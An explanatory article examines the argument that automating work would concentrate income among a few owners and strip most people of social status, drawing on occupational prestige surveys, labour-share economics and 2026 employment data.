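# Social status after the automation of work

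## Social status, jobs, and the argument that automation would part them

Social status is a person's rank in other people's esteem, so a person can have high status only if others have less. In modern democracies, people mostly hold status informally, without a title or law to back it. Most adults in rich countries get most of their income and much of their status from a job. Automation, the use of machines and now AI systems for tasks that people used to do for pay, could therefore take away both.

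Loss of income is the more familiar worry about automation, but a government could in principle replace lost income with regular payments. It would be harder to replace the esteem people get from their jobs. This leads to the argument that if machines did most of the work, society would split into a small group of owners and a large remainder competing for whatever status was left. The argument depends on several separate claims about wages, property, and what people admire in one another.

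### Class, status and income

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished class from status. A class consists of people whose position in the economy (what they own, what kind of work they do) gives them similar chances in life. Status is social honour. Class affects people whether or not they think about it. An unskilled worker, for example, runs a higher risk of unemployment even without feeling working-class. Status exists only so far as people perceive it and to some degree accept it. It shows in who befriends and marries whom and in which tastes seem fitting for whom. Income, the money a person receives over a year, is distinct from both. A bank clerk and a self-employed electrician can have the same income but differ in class and status.

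Chan and Goldthorpe, in *Class and Status* (2007), used British data to test whether Weber's distinction between class and status makes any practical difference. They measured status through friendship. Close friends usually treat each other as equals, so occupations whose members often befriend one another probably have similar status. From survey data on friends' jobs, they worked out how far apart 31 groups of occupations lie. The main dimension of these distances ran from higher professionals, such as doctors and solicitors, down to general labourers. Once they allowed for education, income had no significant link with status. Filing clerks rank eighth in status, ten places above managers of plants, depots and building sites.

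They then put class and status into the same statistical models to see which predicted what. Among 2,860 people whom a British survey followed from 1991 to 2002, 299 spent a year or more out of work in total. The odds of this were about four times as high for unskilled workers as for higher managers and professionals, and still nearly three times as high after allowing for status, which had no significant effect of its own. Class also predicted whether people voted Conservative or Labour in 1997 and 2001, while status did not. But in a 2001 survey of 3,819 people in England, status predicted who went to plays and ballet as well as to the cinema, while class mostly did not. For a childless woman of 40 in London earning £25,000, being at the top of the status scale instead of the bottom added 23 to 26 percentage points to the probability of having such broad tastes. Status, not class, also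 predicted whether people held libertarian or authoritarian views.

These results cover one country around the turn of the century, and Chan and Goldthorpe acknowledge that people's dispositions may influence their choice of both jobs and tastes. Oesch, Lipps and colleagues (2025), in *Occupational earning potential*, are more doubtful about separating class from status. Drawing on several earlier studies, they argue that measures of class, prestige and status correlate strongly because one hierarchy underlies them all. Both findings can be true, since two correlated measures may still predict different things when a model contains both. At present the same job determines a person's class and provides much of their status, so data of this kind can hardly show what happens to status when the job disappears.

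### How surveys rank jobs

The more common way to measure the standing of jobs is to ask people about it, and sociologists call the result occupational prestige. NORC at the University of Chicago has run national surveys of it in the United States since 1947. *Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey* (Smith and Son, 2014) describes the fourth round. Interviewers handed each of 1,001 people 90 cards with job titles, one at a time, and asked them to place each card on a ladder of nine boxes, from 1 for the lowest possible social standing to 9 for the highest. Surgeons averaged 7.7, lawyers 6.4, public grade school teachers 5.8, bus drivers 3.9, janitors 3.0 and telephone solicitors 2.5. Researchers usually convert these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 by subtracting one and multiplying by 12.5, which gives surgeons about 84 and janitors 25.

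Pay and education together account for 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in jobs' prestige scores, according to Nakao's encyclopedia entry *Occupational Prestige*. Hout, Smith and Marsden (2015), in *Prestige and Socioeconomic Scores for the 2010 Census Codes*, found that the two carried equal weight in the 2012 ratings, whereas education had outweighed pay in the 1960s and in 1989. Chan and Goldthorpe see the close link with pay and education as a reason to distrust prestige scores as a measure of status, because raters may simply be judging how good a job is to have.

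Whatever the scores measure, they have changed very little. According to Nakao's entry, the 1947 ratings correlate at .99 with those of the mid-1960s, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and those of the mid-1960s correlate at .96 with those of 1989. The scores are also similar across countries. In 1977 the sociologist Donald Treiman compared the United States with 59 other societies and found an average correlation of .84, with Canada at .98 and Zaire lowest at .54. Later sociologists named this pattern the Treiman constant.

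The near-perfect figures describe averages over many raters. Individual raters agree much less. Nakao and Treas, in *Computing 1989 Occupational Prestige Scores*, correlated each person's ratings with those of the whole sample and found a mean correlation of only about .61. The correlation was negative for 41 of 1,158 people, in some cases possibly because somebody had handled the cards in the wrong order.

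Even the averages may be less fixed than the American record suggests. *Is the “Treiman constant” actually constant?* (Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga, 2025) compares Spanish surveys of occupational prestige from 1991 and 2013. The rank correlation between the two years was .73 across 66 broad groups of occupations and .56 across 207 narrower ones. Legislators and senior officials fell from 5th place to last. Care assistants in nursing rose from 133rd to 32nd, firefighters from 88th to 15th and building electricians from 144th to 54th. Pay does not seem to explain the changes, because the ranking of occupations by wages stayed much the same.

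Some of this may be a passing mood. In 2013 about 26 per cent of the Spanish workforce was unemployed, and many people blamed politicians and bankers. Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga also had to convert the later survey into an older classification of jobs, which could add noise. Most professions stayed near the top and most unskilled jobs near the bottom. Still, a fall from 5th to 207th is too large to be only noise, and it suggests that a group can lose its standing within a generation when the public changes its opinion of the group's worth. Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga also conjecture that machines removed many skilled manual jobs, and that people then came to see the remaining tradesmen as necessary and gave them more credit. Their data cannot show whether this is why tradesmen gained status.

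### Where the surveys put people without jobs

All these scales rank jobs against other jobs. The argument about automation needs a comparison between having a job and having none, but the surveys offer very little on this, and "unemployed" was not among the titles to be rated. In 1989 NORC's respondents rated "housewife" and "retiree". Hout and colleagues dropped both for 2012, saying that the US Census Bureau does not classify them as occupations. They kept two other titles that are not census occupations, "panhandler" and "street corner drug dealer", which averaged 2.1 and 1.9. The lowest-rated ordinary jobs, such as clearing restaurant tables, got 2.3.

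When someone has no current job, researchers usually rely on a past one. Oesch and colleagues use the former occupation of homemakers and retired people as a proxy for their present position, and they note that past occupation is also informative about the unemployed. The American Community Survey, a large government household survey, has a similar rule. In the version reproduced in the PhenX Toolkit, a catalogue of standard research measures, the survey records people without work under their last job if they held it within the previous five years. People who have been out of work longer, or who have never had a job, have no occupation under this rule.

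This does little harm while nearly everyone has worked at some point, but it would fail in a society where many people never had. It also weakens one kind of evidence that jobs confer standing, because researchers who infer status from occupations have already assumed the link. Nakao's entry notes that the assumption may hold in most industrial countries but deserves a closer look.

### Labour, capital and who gets the income

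The rest of the argument needs a few terms from economics. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, and the capital share is what goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and the like. Capital and labour are substitutes if adding capital raises the capital share, and complements if adding capital lowers it. (Economists say "gross" substitutes and complements.)

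An economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40, and then doubles its machines while the number of workers stays the same. In a standard textbook model where machines can replace workers fairly easily, output rises to about 136. Workers get 70 and owners get 66, which raises the owners' share, or capital share, from 40 to 49 per cent. Where machines replace workers only with difficulty, output rises to 125, workers get 94 and owners get 31, or 25 per cent. Total wages rise in both cases, so a rising capital share does not by itself mean falling wages.

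### The argument in five steps

The argument that automation would cut people off from status combines claims from different literatures, and few of the people who defend one claim have tested the others.

1. Machines do most work, so paid work becomes rare or poorly paid. If a machine can do a task for ten dollars an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than that for the same result. The limiting case is full automation, in which machines can do every task that people are now paid for.

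2. Income goes to the owners of the machines, who are few. This adds something to step 1. A high capital share makes nobody poor if everybody owns some capital, so the step also needs ownership to be concentrated and to stay that way.

3. Jobs now give most adults their standing. The prestige surveys support this, with the reservation that they mostly take it for granted. There is a small piece of more direct evidence in the 2012 survey, where one group of 86 raters had a card reading "my own occupation" and placed it at 5.4 on average, above the typical job title, which scored about 4.5.

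4. Nothing else would give most people standing. This is a forecast, and surveys of jobs cannot test it. Weber's account leaves room for doubt, because status can attach to birth or ethnicity as well as to occupation, and there have been societies that honoured people for not having to work.

5. Status is scarce by nature, so everyone outside the owning group competes for what remains. Only ten people in a hundred can be in the top tenth, however rich all hundred become, and economists call goods with this property positional.

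Steps 1 and 2 are economic claims, although tax and inheritance law also help determine how many owners there are. Steps 3 and 4 are sociological claims. Step 5 is partly true by definition, because ranks are necessarily scarce, but people will compete for them only if they care about rank, which is a question for sociology or psychology.

The prestige surveys give a reason to hesitate over step 5. Respondents don't have to rank any job below another, and can put every card in a high box on the ladder. Five people in 2012 put every card in box 5, which Smith and Son think may have been a refusal to recognise any hierarchy. Between 1964 and 1989 the mean score for 160 job titles rose from 45.2 to 47.5 on the 100-point scale and the spread narrowed, with low-status service and farm jobs gaining in particular. Esteem in this sense, unlike rank, can grow for nearly everyone at once. The surveys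 do not measure whether people would miss esteem or rank more.

The full conclusion depends on all five steps, but a person can accept some and reject others. Someone who thinks paid work will continue rejects step 1 but may accept the rest. Someone else may expect machines to take nearly all jobs and a few owners to collect the income, but reject step 4 because people already admire good parents and amateur athletes, who earn nothing from parenting or sport. Spreading ownership widely would make step 2 false but leave steps 3 to 5 unchanged, so people without jobs could live comfortably and still lack status.

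Step 1 also covers two different outcomes, since work could become rare or become poorly paid. If jobs survive at low wages, the two ways of measuring status lead to different forecasts. On Chan and Goldthorpe's friendship scale, where income hardly matters once education is controlled for, a job could lose much of its pay and keep most of its standing. On the prestige ladder, where pay counted for as much as credentials in 2012, its standing would probably fall along with the wage.

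## The case that automation leaves a rich few and a large class without standing

No single writer defends all five steps. Proponents argue mainly for the first two, that machines take over the work and that a few owners get the income, and they tend to assume the loss of standing. The economic part goes back at least to *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), in which the British economist James Meade complained that people who discussed automation asked only how everyone would fill their leisure. He thought the harder question was what would happen if output per hour became extremely high and nearly all of it went to a few property owners.

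Meade's argument depends on the difference between the average and marginal product of workers. The average product, or output per head, determines how much there is to share. But a competitive employer pays roughly the marginal product, which is what one more worker would add to output. Automation can raise the average product a great deal while the marginal product hardly moves or even falls, and the difference goes to the owners of machines and land. He had studied an extreme case in Mauritius, a crowded sugar island with so many workers that the efficient wage was very low. Paying that wage would have left most of the national income with a few "sugar barons".

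He also made a rough estimate of the effect for Britain. In 1959 the richest 5 per cent of people received about 66 per cent of all income from property but only 17 per cent of all earnings. If earnings made up 85 per cent of total income, this group received 0.66 × 15 + 0.17 × 85, or about 24 per cent of the total. If automation cut earnings to 75 per cent of total income, the group would receive 29 per cent, even though neither property nor earnings had become less equal. With earnings at 25 per cent, the same calculation gives 54 per cent.

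Meade expected most people to keep working, but in badly paid jobs. Automated industries would need few workers, and the others would compete for the remaining jobs and push wages down. Many would become servants of the very rich. He called this outcome the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise", with its "butlers, footmen, kitchen maids, and other hangers-on", and found it hideous.

### Why labour's share would fall

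Meade said only that automation might have this effect. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives a reason to expect it. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow through the generations because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future, because machines will be able to replace people more easily.

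Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms replace labour with capital. If wages rise 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use 5 per cent more, it is 0.5. Capital and labour are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

In the standard formula for an economy with a constant elasticity σ, output is

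Y = [0.4K^ρ + 0.6L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where K is capital, L is labour and 0.4 is the weight on capital. Set K and L to 1 at the start, so that owners begin with 40 per cent of income. If capital per worker then grows k-fold, the owners' share becomes 0.4k^ρ / (0.4k^ρ + 0.6). The earlier example, in which an economy doubled its machines, used the same formula. The table shows the result of a tenfold increase in machines per worker, starting from an output of 100.

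| | Start | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 156 | 348 |
| Workers receive | 60 | 146 | 112 |
| Owners receive | 40 | 10 | 236 |
| Capital share | 40% | 6% | 68% |

If machines need people to run them and all owners accumulate more machines, the owners' income falls to a quarter of its former level, because extra machines add little without extra workers, just as a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. If machines can replace people, accumulation raises owners' income almost sixfold, and a hundredfold increase in machines would bring their share of total income to 87 per cent.

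Trammell and Patel believe that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has so far been below 1. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not replace labour easily, at least in the United States. They also point out that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which would make little sense if labour were not the scarce input. That is why they think capital accumulation has corrected itself in the past, by lowering returns and raising wages.

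Full automation would end this correction. At present an additional machine is worth little if nobody is free to operate it. Once robots can run, repair and build other robots, each new batch supplies the labour it needs, so the value of an additional robot falls only slowly as their number grows. Capital can then expand without more people, and the owners' share of income rises towards 100 per cent. For this to happen, buyers need only find machine-made alternatives close enough that they don't shift their spending to the human versions, a premise Trammell and Patel accept without arguing for it at length.

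None of this requires wages to fall, and Trammell and Patel allow that pay might be very high in absolute terms. Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI is more pessimistic. His *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as technology that can replace people in all tasks, and treats each AI worker as an addition to the labour supply. If land, energy or something else that production needs cannot grow as fast, each further worker adds less output and the wage falls. AI could raise productivity quickly enough to outweigh this for many years, but Barnett thinks innovation must eventually run into physical limits.

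Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to live on is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He accepts the usual reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they give up less than machines would by doing it. But the principle shows only that both sides gain from trade, not that people earn enough to eat. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, state payments or charity.

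### Who would own the machines

The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality in income or wealth, runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

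Trammell and Patel expect inequality to go higher, because poorer people tend to own assets that would gain less from automation. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a modest house contributes nothing to making computers or robots. Company shares should gain far more, but the richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1 per cent. The Gini coefficient for these shares is probably well over 0.9, and stakes in private start-ups are more concentrated still. As an illustration, Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at 0.95 after full automation, the level it would reach if 5 per cent of people shared all the income equally and the rest had none. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

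Even the figure of 0.95 depends on everyone saving the same proportion of income and earning the same return from then on. An equation in Meade's lectures helps explain why this matters. A person's property grows at the rate S(E + VK)/K, where K is the property, V its rate of return, E the person's earnings and S the proportion of income saved. Suppose two people each earn 100, save a fifth of their income and get 5 per cent on their property, but one owns 100 and the other 1,000. The small property grows by 21 per cent in a year and the large one by 3 per cent, so the smaller owner is catching up. If both people lose their earnings, each property grows by 1 per cent and the smaller owner stops catching up, while a person who owns nothing has nothing to save from.

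Once people no longer earn wages, any lasting difference in saving or returns widens the wealth gap indefinitely. If capital earns 20 per cent a year, a family that saves 90 per cent of its income will be about eight times as rich after thirty years as one that started level and saved half. Historically the rich have saved more. They have also earned higher returns, as Meade noted of Britain. This is partly because some investments carry fixed costs that only large investors can bear, and partly because firms often grow fastest while they are private and closed to small savers. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000.

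Heirs who squander money and newcomers who found companies have limited old fortunes. In an automated economy, the entrepreneurs would be machines that somebody owns, and family trusts could stop heirs from spending. Trammell and Patel concede that AI might also help small savers to pool their money and invest it as well as the rich do, though they doubt this would close the gap. They see a global, progressive tax on capital as almost the only remedy.

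### Objections from economists

The economist Brian Albrecht replied in January 2026 with *Will AI Prove Piketty Right*. He finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income but argues that the share need not approach 100 per cent. People keep adding machines only while the return covers the machines' yearly loss of value plus the 3 to 5 per cent that savers want for postponing consumption. Returns fall as machines multiply, and if they drop below that level, accumulation stops.

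The formula above can show where accumulation ends. With an elasticity of 2, the return on capital falls towards 40 per cent of its starting level but never below it. If the return starts at 12 per cent and the hurdle is 9, accumulation ends when capital per worker has roughly tripled and owners receive 53 per cent of income. If the hurdle were 4 per cent, accumulation would never end and the owners' share would approach 100 per cent.

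AI might also raise the return that machines must earn, because quick progress makes last year's equipment obsolete. Albrecht estimates that if hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year, machines must return about 33 per cent a year indefinitely, no matter how many there are. He doesn't claim to know whether easier substitution or faster obsolescence would have the larger effect. In his middle scenario, owners take 50, 60 or 70 per cent of income and labour still matters.

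I think the objection weakens the prediction of a 0.95 Gini coefficient, but most of the worry about inequality remains. With earnings at 30 per cent of income, Meade's 1959 figures would give the richest 5 per cent about half of all income. The objection weakens the step about work more, because in Albrecht's middle scenario people still have jobs, and in the standard model their wages have risen.

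The American economist Paul Krugman expects a slower version of the same shift. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (October 2026), he writes that labour's share of American income was already falling rapidly before the AI boom and is now likely to fall faster. Data centres draw investment away from factories and housing, and they employ very few people. Krugman does not expect mass unemployment, but he does expect slower wage growth and thinks real wages could conceivably fall. He also calls a model with only workers and capitalists "much too simplistic", since neither group is uniform. Trammell and Patel's own figures lend this some support. The 40 per cent of American households between the top tenth and the bottom half hold 6 per cent of public shares, so they are neither owners in Meade's sense nor people without property.

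### When nobody can rise by working

Inequality is easier to bear if people can move up. In December 2024 the blogger L Rudolf L argued, in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, that automation would close the main way to do so. People without money can now beat people with it because talent is hard to buy. Good people are rare, hard to recognise and often committed to their own projects. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to fly. After automation, an owner could copy an AI that does research as often as the budget allowed, and the copies would work on anything.

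L Rudolf L expects nearly all the ways outsiders have risen to narrow. Investors could fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups without looking for a human founder. AI would overtake people in the hard sciences, and a flood of machine-written ideas would drown out the individual thinker. Politics might be affected least, because voters probably want a human in the job and politicians make the rules.

L Rudolf L also does not expect governments to reset the ranking. Large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and hardly ever from deliberate policy. Modern states have had a reason to treat their citizens well, because a strong state needed educated and productive people. That reason weakens when machines do the work and the fighting.

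In the best case, the result resembles Norway, but richer and more unequal, with AI in place of oil. Everyone lives comfortably, but ambition shrinks to "local social and political games within your social network and class". Anyone with wider importance would owe it to something they or a relative did before the change, such as an uncle's job at OpenAI, much as feudal families traced their rank to an ancestor's part in a battle. L Rudolf L has since objected that readers made too much of inequality between individuals. The essay's main concern was that states and companies would stop needing people.

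The claim that starting wealth fixes rank is probably too strong. In Trammell and Patel's account, patient savers pull ahead of impatient ones with equal wealth, so rank would still shift among people who own something. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave a more extreme example in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (January 2025). If capital returned a thousandfold in the first year after the transition, a person who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million by the second year, while a less thrifty neighbour would still have $50,000. The claim holds up better for the gap between the largest fortunes and everyone else's, which no amount of saving would close.

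### The "permanent underclass"

A popular version of this worry spread through the AI industry as a joke that you have some number of years left to escape the permanent underclass. Jasmine Sun wrote in an April 2026 *New York Times* essay, excerpted in the blog New Savanna (2026), that most people she knew in the industry thought the typical person was "screwed" and had no idea what to do about it. She added that most economists and AI experts do not expect such an outcome. By September, Milanović and Gilman (2026) had titled an essay on AI and meritocracy *The End Of Upward Mobility*.

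Alexander answered the joke in January 2026 with *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He says the people who repeat it are well off and afraid of missing out on great wealth. He thinks a few oligarchs would take everything only in a narrow band of outcomes between human extinction and abundance for all, and that ordinary people would be fine even then. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so he suggests that the worst case for an ordinary person might be owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander also argues that future historians will study the people who lived through the transition, and that a small act of kindness now might earn more lasting fame than a large fortune.

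The joke's truth doesn't depend on who repeats it. Getting a moon depends on the generosity of the very rich, and a reader of L Rudolf L's essay objected that generosity towards distant strangers may be an accident of one culture. The argument about fame is also incomplete, because it helps only people alive now. Someone born fifty years after the transition could not have taken part in it, which is close to what L Rudolf L feared for the children of the future.

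Others reject the property rules that such forecasts assume. The post *on owning galaxies* calls it unimaginative to suppose that today's property rights would survive the automation of work, so that shares in an AI company could one day buy galaxies. In July 2026 *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* criticized the ending of the scenario *AI 2040* for accepting a permanent underclass, rich by present standards, as tolerable. In that scenario the wealthy take control because people can sell their claims on space in exchange for assets on Earth. The post replies that lawmakers could ban such sales.

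### From unequal wealth to lost status

Most of these writers describe what would happen to income and power and leave the effects on status implied. Meade, however, addresses status directly. He held that "an unequal distribution of property means an unequal distribution of power and status", even where taxes have evened out incomes. Property gives its owners security, bargaining strength and the ability to live for a time without pleasing anybody, while people without it must keep satisfying an employer or qualifying for a public payment.

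This explains well why equal incomes would not make people equals. It is a better argument about power than about esteem, since a person can depend on a state pension and still have their neighbours' respect. Meade comes closer to esteem when he discusses actors, dancers and painters. He thought they would be "poor sycophants" of very rich patrons, but that if property were widely spread, they could do the same work without humiliation for people of equal income and status. On this view, service is demeaning because of the gap in income and status between buyer and seller.

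Studies of jobs only partly support the idea that wealth brings status. Pay mattered a lot in prestige ratings but hardly at all when researchers measured status by who is friends with whom. Both kinds of study also looked at income rather than accumulated wealth, so neither can show how people would regard someone a million times richer.

Status also depends on whom people compare themselves with. If nineteen people in twenty lived on the same basic income, they would be poorer than the owners but more equal to each other in money than neighbours are today. Alexander imagines the rich living on worlds of their own, so that the average person never meets anyone richer or poorer. Unless people compared themselves with those they had only heard about, the size of the fortunes would then do little to lower their standing, and any large loss would have to come from the disappearance of jobs.

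In L Rudolf L's best case, people still have something to compete for within their own circle. The reader who doubted the generosity of the rich agreed with most of the essay but thought it overstated the loss of mobility. That reader expected social contact, perhaps mostly through games, to keep affecting status. If that is right, friends and neighbours would still think more highly of some people than others, but people would lose the standing that a job title now gives them among strangers.

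## The case that paid work will go on, and what the record of automation shows

Many economists reject the first of the five steps, that machines will leave people with little paid work. They accept that AI can do a growing part of what people now do for pay. But machines take over individual tasks, and a job usually contains many tasks and picks up new ones over time.

### What happens to a job when machines take some of its tasks

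The standard version of this argument is the model in *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019). In this model, production is a list of tasks, and firms give each task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves tasks to machines, which lowers the demand for labour (the displacement effect). It also cuts costs, so firms may sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks that machines cannot yet do also appear, and these raise the demand for labour again (the reinstatement effect).

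A hypothetical office has 100 clerks who keep accounts for other businesses and divide their time evenly among ten tasks. Software takes over four of the tasks, such as recording transactions and reconciling bank statements, at a quarter of what the clerks cost. With the same customers, the office now needs 60 clerks. But its costs have fallen by 30 per cent, and if lower prices bring in 20 per cent more work, it needs 72. If customers then also want fraud checks and advice on cash flow, and each takes as long as one of the old tasks, the office needs 96 clerks. That is almost as many as before, although wages have fallen from 100 to 89 per cent of its costs.

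If the software instead cost nearly as much as the clerks it replaced, prices would hardly fall, and the office would lose 40 jobs and gain little new business to make up for them. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies like this "so-so."

They also analysed American industry data, and attribute the slower growth of employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The balance had therefore moved against workers before modern AI existed. However, they infer the movement of tasks from industry statistics, so other changes that reduce labour's share of an industry's income could look like automation.

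### Jobs that survive with lower pay

The model counts how many tasks machines take over, but it also matters which ones. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Pay is hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
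| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

For accounting clerks, computers mostly removed the easy part of the job, such as basic bookkeeping, and left problems that needed training to solve. Fewer people could do the work, and their pay rose by 39 per cent. For inventory clerks, computers removed the harder part, such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices. The remaining work was mostly counting, stocking and weighing. Because almost anyone could do this, many more people took the job, and pay fell by 13 per cent.

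Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured how much expertise a task needs by the words in its official description, on the theory that specialised tasks are described in words that are rare in ordinary English and typical of one field. They compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to lose pay and gain workers relative to the average. Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks might have fallen instead because cheaper bookkeeping had satisfied the demand for it.

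An occupation that changed as inventory clerking did would probably lose prestige even while employing more people, because it would pay less and require less training.

New occupations may offset some of the losses from automation. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises a 2026 paper by Autor and three colleagues, who found that 18 per cent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. People in new kinds of work earned more than similar people in older occupations. This pay advantage was four times as large where the new work came from technology as where it came from changing tastes or demographics, but it shrank as more people learned the skills.

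Workers under 30 and workers with advanced degrees are more likely to hold these new jobs. Recent new work for people without a college degree is more often in health and personal services, where pay tends to be lower. The 18 per cent figure also means about four in five workers were still in occupations that existed in 1970, so paid work has lasted mainly because old occupations survived.

### Why organisations may slow things down

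Firms may be slow to use a machine that can do a task. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly, but they argue that how fast people and organisations change will determine the pace of that transformation. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want faster testing, so they do not regard such obstacles as permanent or always useful.

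Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Factories were similarly slow to benefit from electricity. Owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came only when they rearranged whole factories around the new power source, decades after the first power stations opened.

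The weakness of this argument is that it concerns only the speed of automation. A new company that starts with AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) has no old organisation to rearrange, and it can take customers from companies that do. If machines could eventually do everything, slow organisations would delay the end of paid work but not prevent it. The delay would still help, because people could retire from a declining occupation and their children could choose another.

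Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified results and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Many jobs include open-ended work, such as deciding which problem a client actually has. But the gap may not last, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly as models improve.

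### Farms and early factories

The largest transition on record is the move out of farming. About 40 per cent of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent are now. Machines took over most of the work once done by those who left, yet there was no lasting mass unemployment. Unemployment was very high in the 1930s, but it fell again while farm jobs went on disappearing. As people grew richer, they spent a smaller share of their income on food, and factories, offices, shops and hospitals hired the workers farms no longer needed.

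Farming's share of employment shrank slowly over the century. Each year's share was on average about 3 per cent smaller than the last, and the number of farm jobs fell more slowly still because the whole workforce was growing. If careers last forty years, about 2.5 per cent of workers retire each year. So in principle farming could have shrunk this much without any farmer changing occupation, if enough farmers' children did something else. In practice many farmers did have to leave, particularly in the middle of the century, when the decline was faster. In an occupation that shrank by 20 per cent a year, most workers would have to leave before they retired.

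British workers fared much worse in the early Industrial Revolution. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson draws on the economic historian Robert Allen to describe the "Engels pause", which she dates from 1760 to 1840. Output per head rose, but labour's share of income fell and real wages stagnated or barely rose. Life expectancy in England and Wales rose little until the 1870s, and crowded, polluted industrial cities had exceptionally high death rates. A typical person born at the start of this period had stopped working before people like them gained anything from the new technology.

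Stevenson thinks something similar could happen early in a transition to AI. A few firms can sell the same model to everyone at almost no extra cost, so profits and output could grow well before ordinary wages do. The long-run record on wages is encouraging, since British workers eventually benefited, but it is less reassuring for any one generation. National averages also hide the towns that lost their main industry.

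### Pay and employment in 2026

Pay in the United States is again lagging behind output, though less than it did in the Engels pause. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in businesses outside farming rose by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while hourly compensation rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation. The labour share was 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November that the share had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War until it started to fall in 2001, as EconoTimes reported in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

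A separate measure also shows a low share for workers. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employee compensation made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, while corporate profits reached a record share. The worldwide decline is smaller. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated in 2025 that labour's share of world income fell from 53.0 per cent in 2014 to 52.4 per cent in 2024. Its method differs from the American one, so the levels are not comparable.

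AI cannot have caused most of the decline in labour's share of American income, which began two decades before chatbots became popular. Economists disagree about how much of it earlier automation caused. Acemoglu and Restrepo make automation a central cause of weak demand for labour. Autor, Dorn and colleagues argued in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that sales had moved to a few very large firms that spend relatively little of their income on wages. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), pointed to firms charging prices further above their costs. These explanations overlap, because some firms may have become large by automating well, so it is hard to say what percentage of the decline automation caused.

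Employment looks much healthier than the labour share. The economist Guy Berger notes in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) that 80.7 per cent of Americans aged 25 to 54 had a job in November 2026, about a percentage point below the record set in 2000. US unemployment was 4.03 per cent, its lowest since January 2025. The International Labour Organization estimates that worldwide unemployment was about 5 per cent in 2024.

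The American unemployment rate can mislead because it omits people who have stopped looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force shrank by a million people over the year and that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Berger thinks the labour force is probably not shrinking yet and warns against reading too much into one month. The employment rate for ages 25 to 54 is a better guide here because it counts everyone in that age group and leaves out most students and pensioners. It was unchanged in November.

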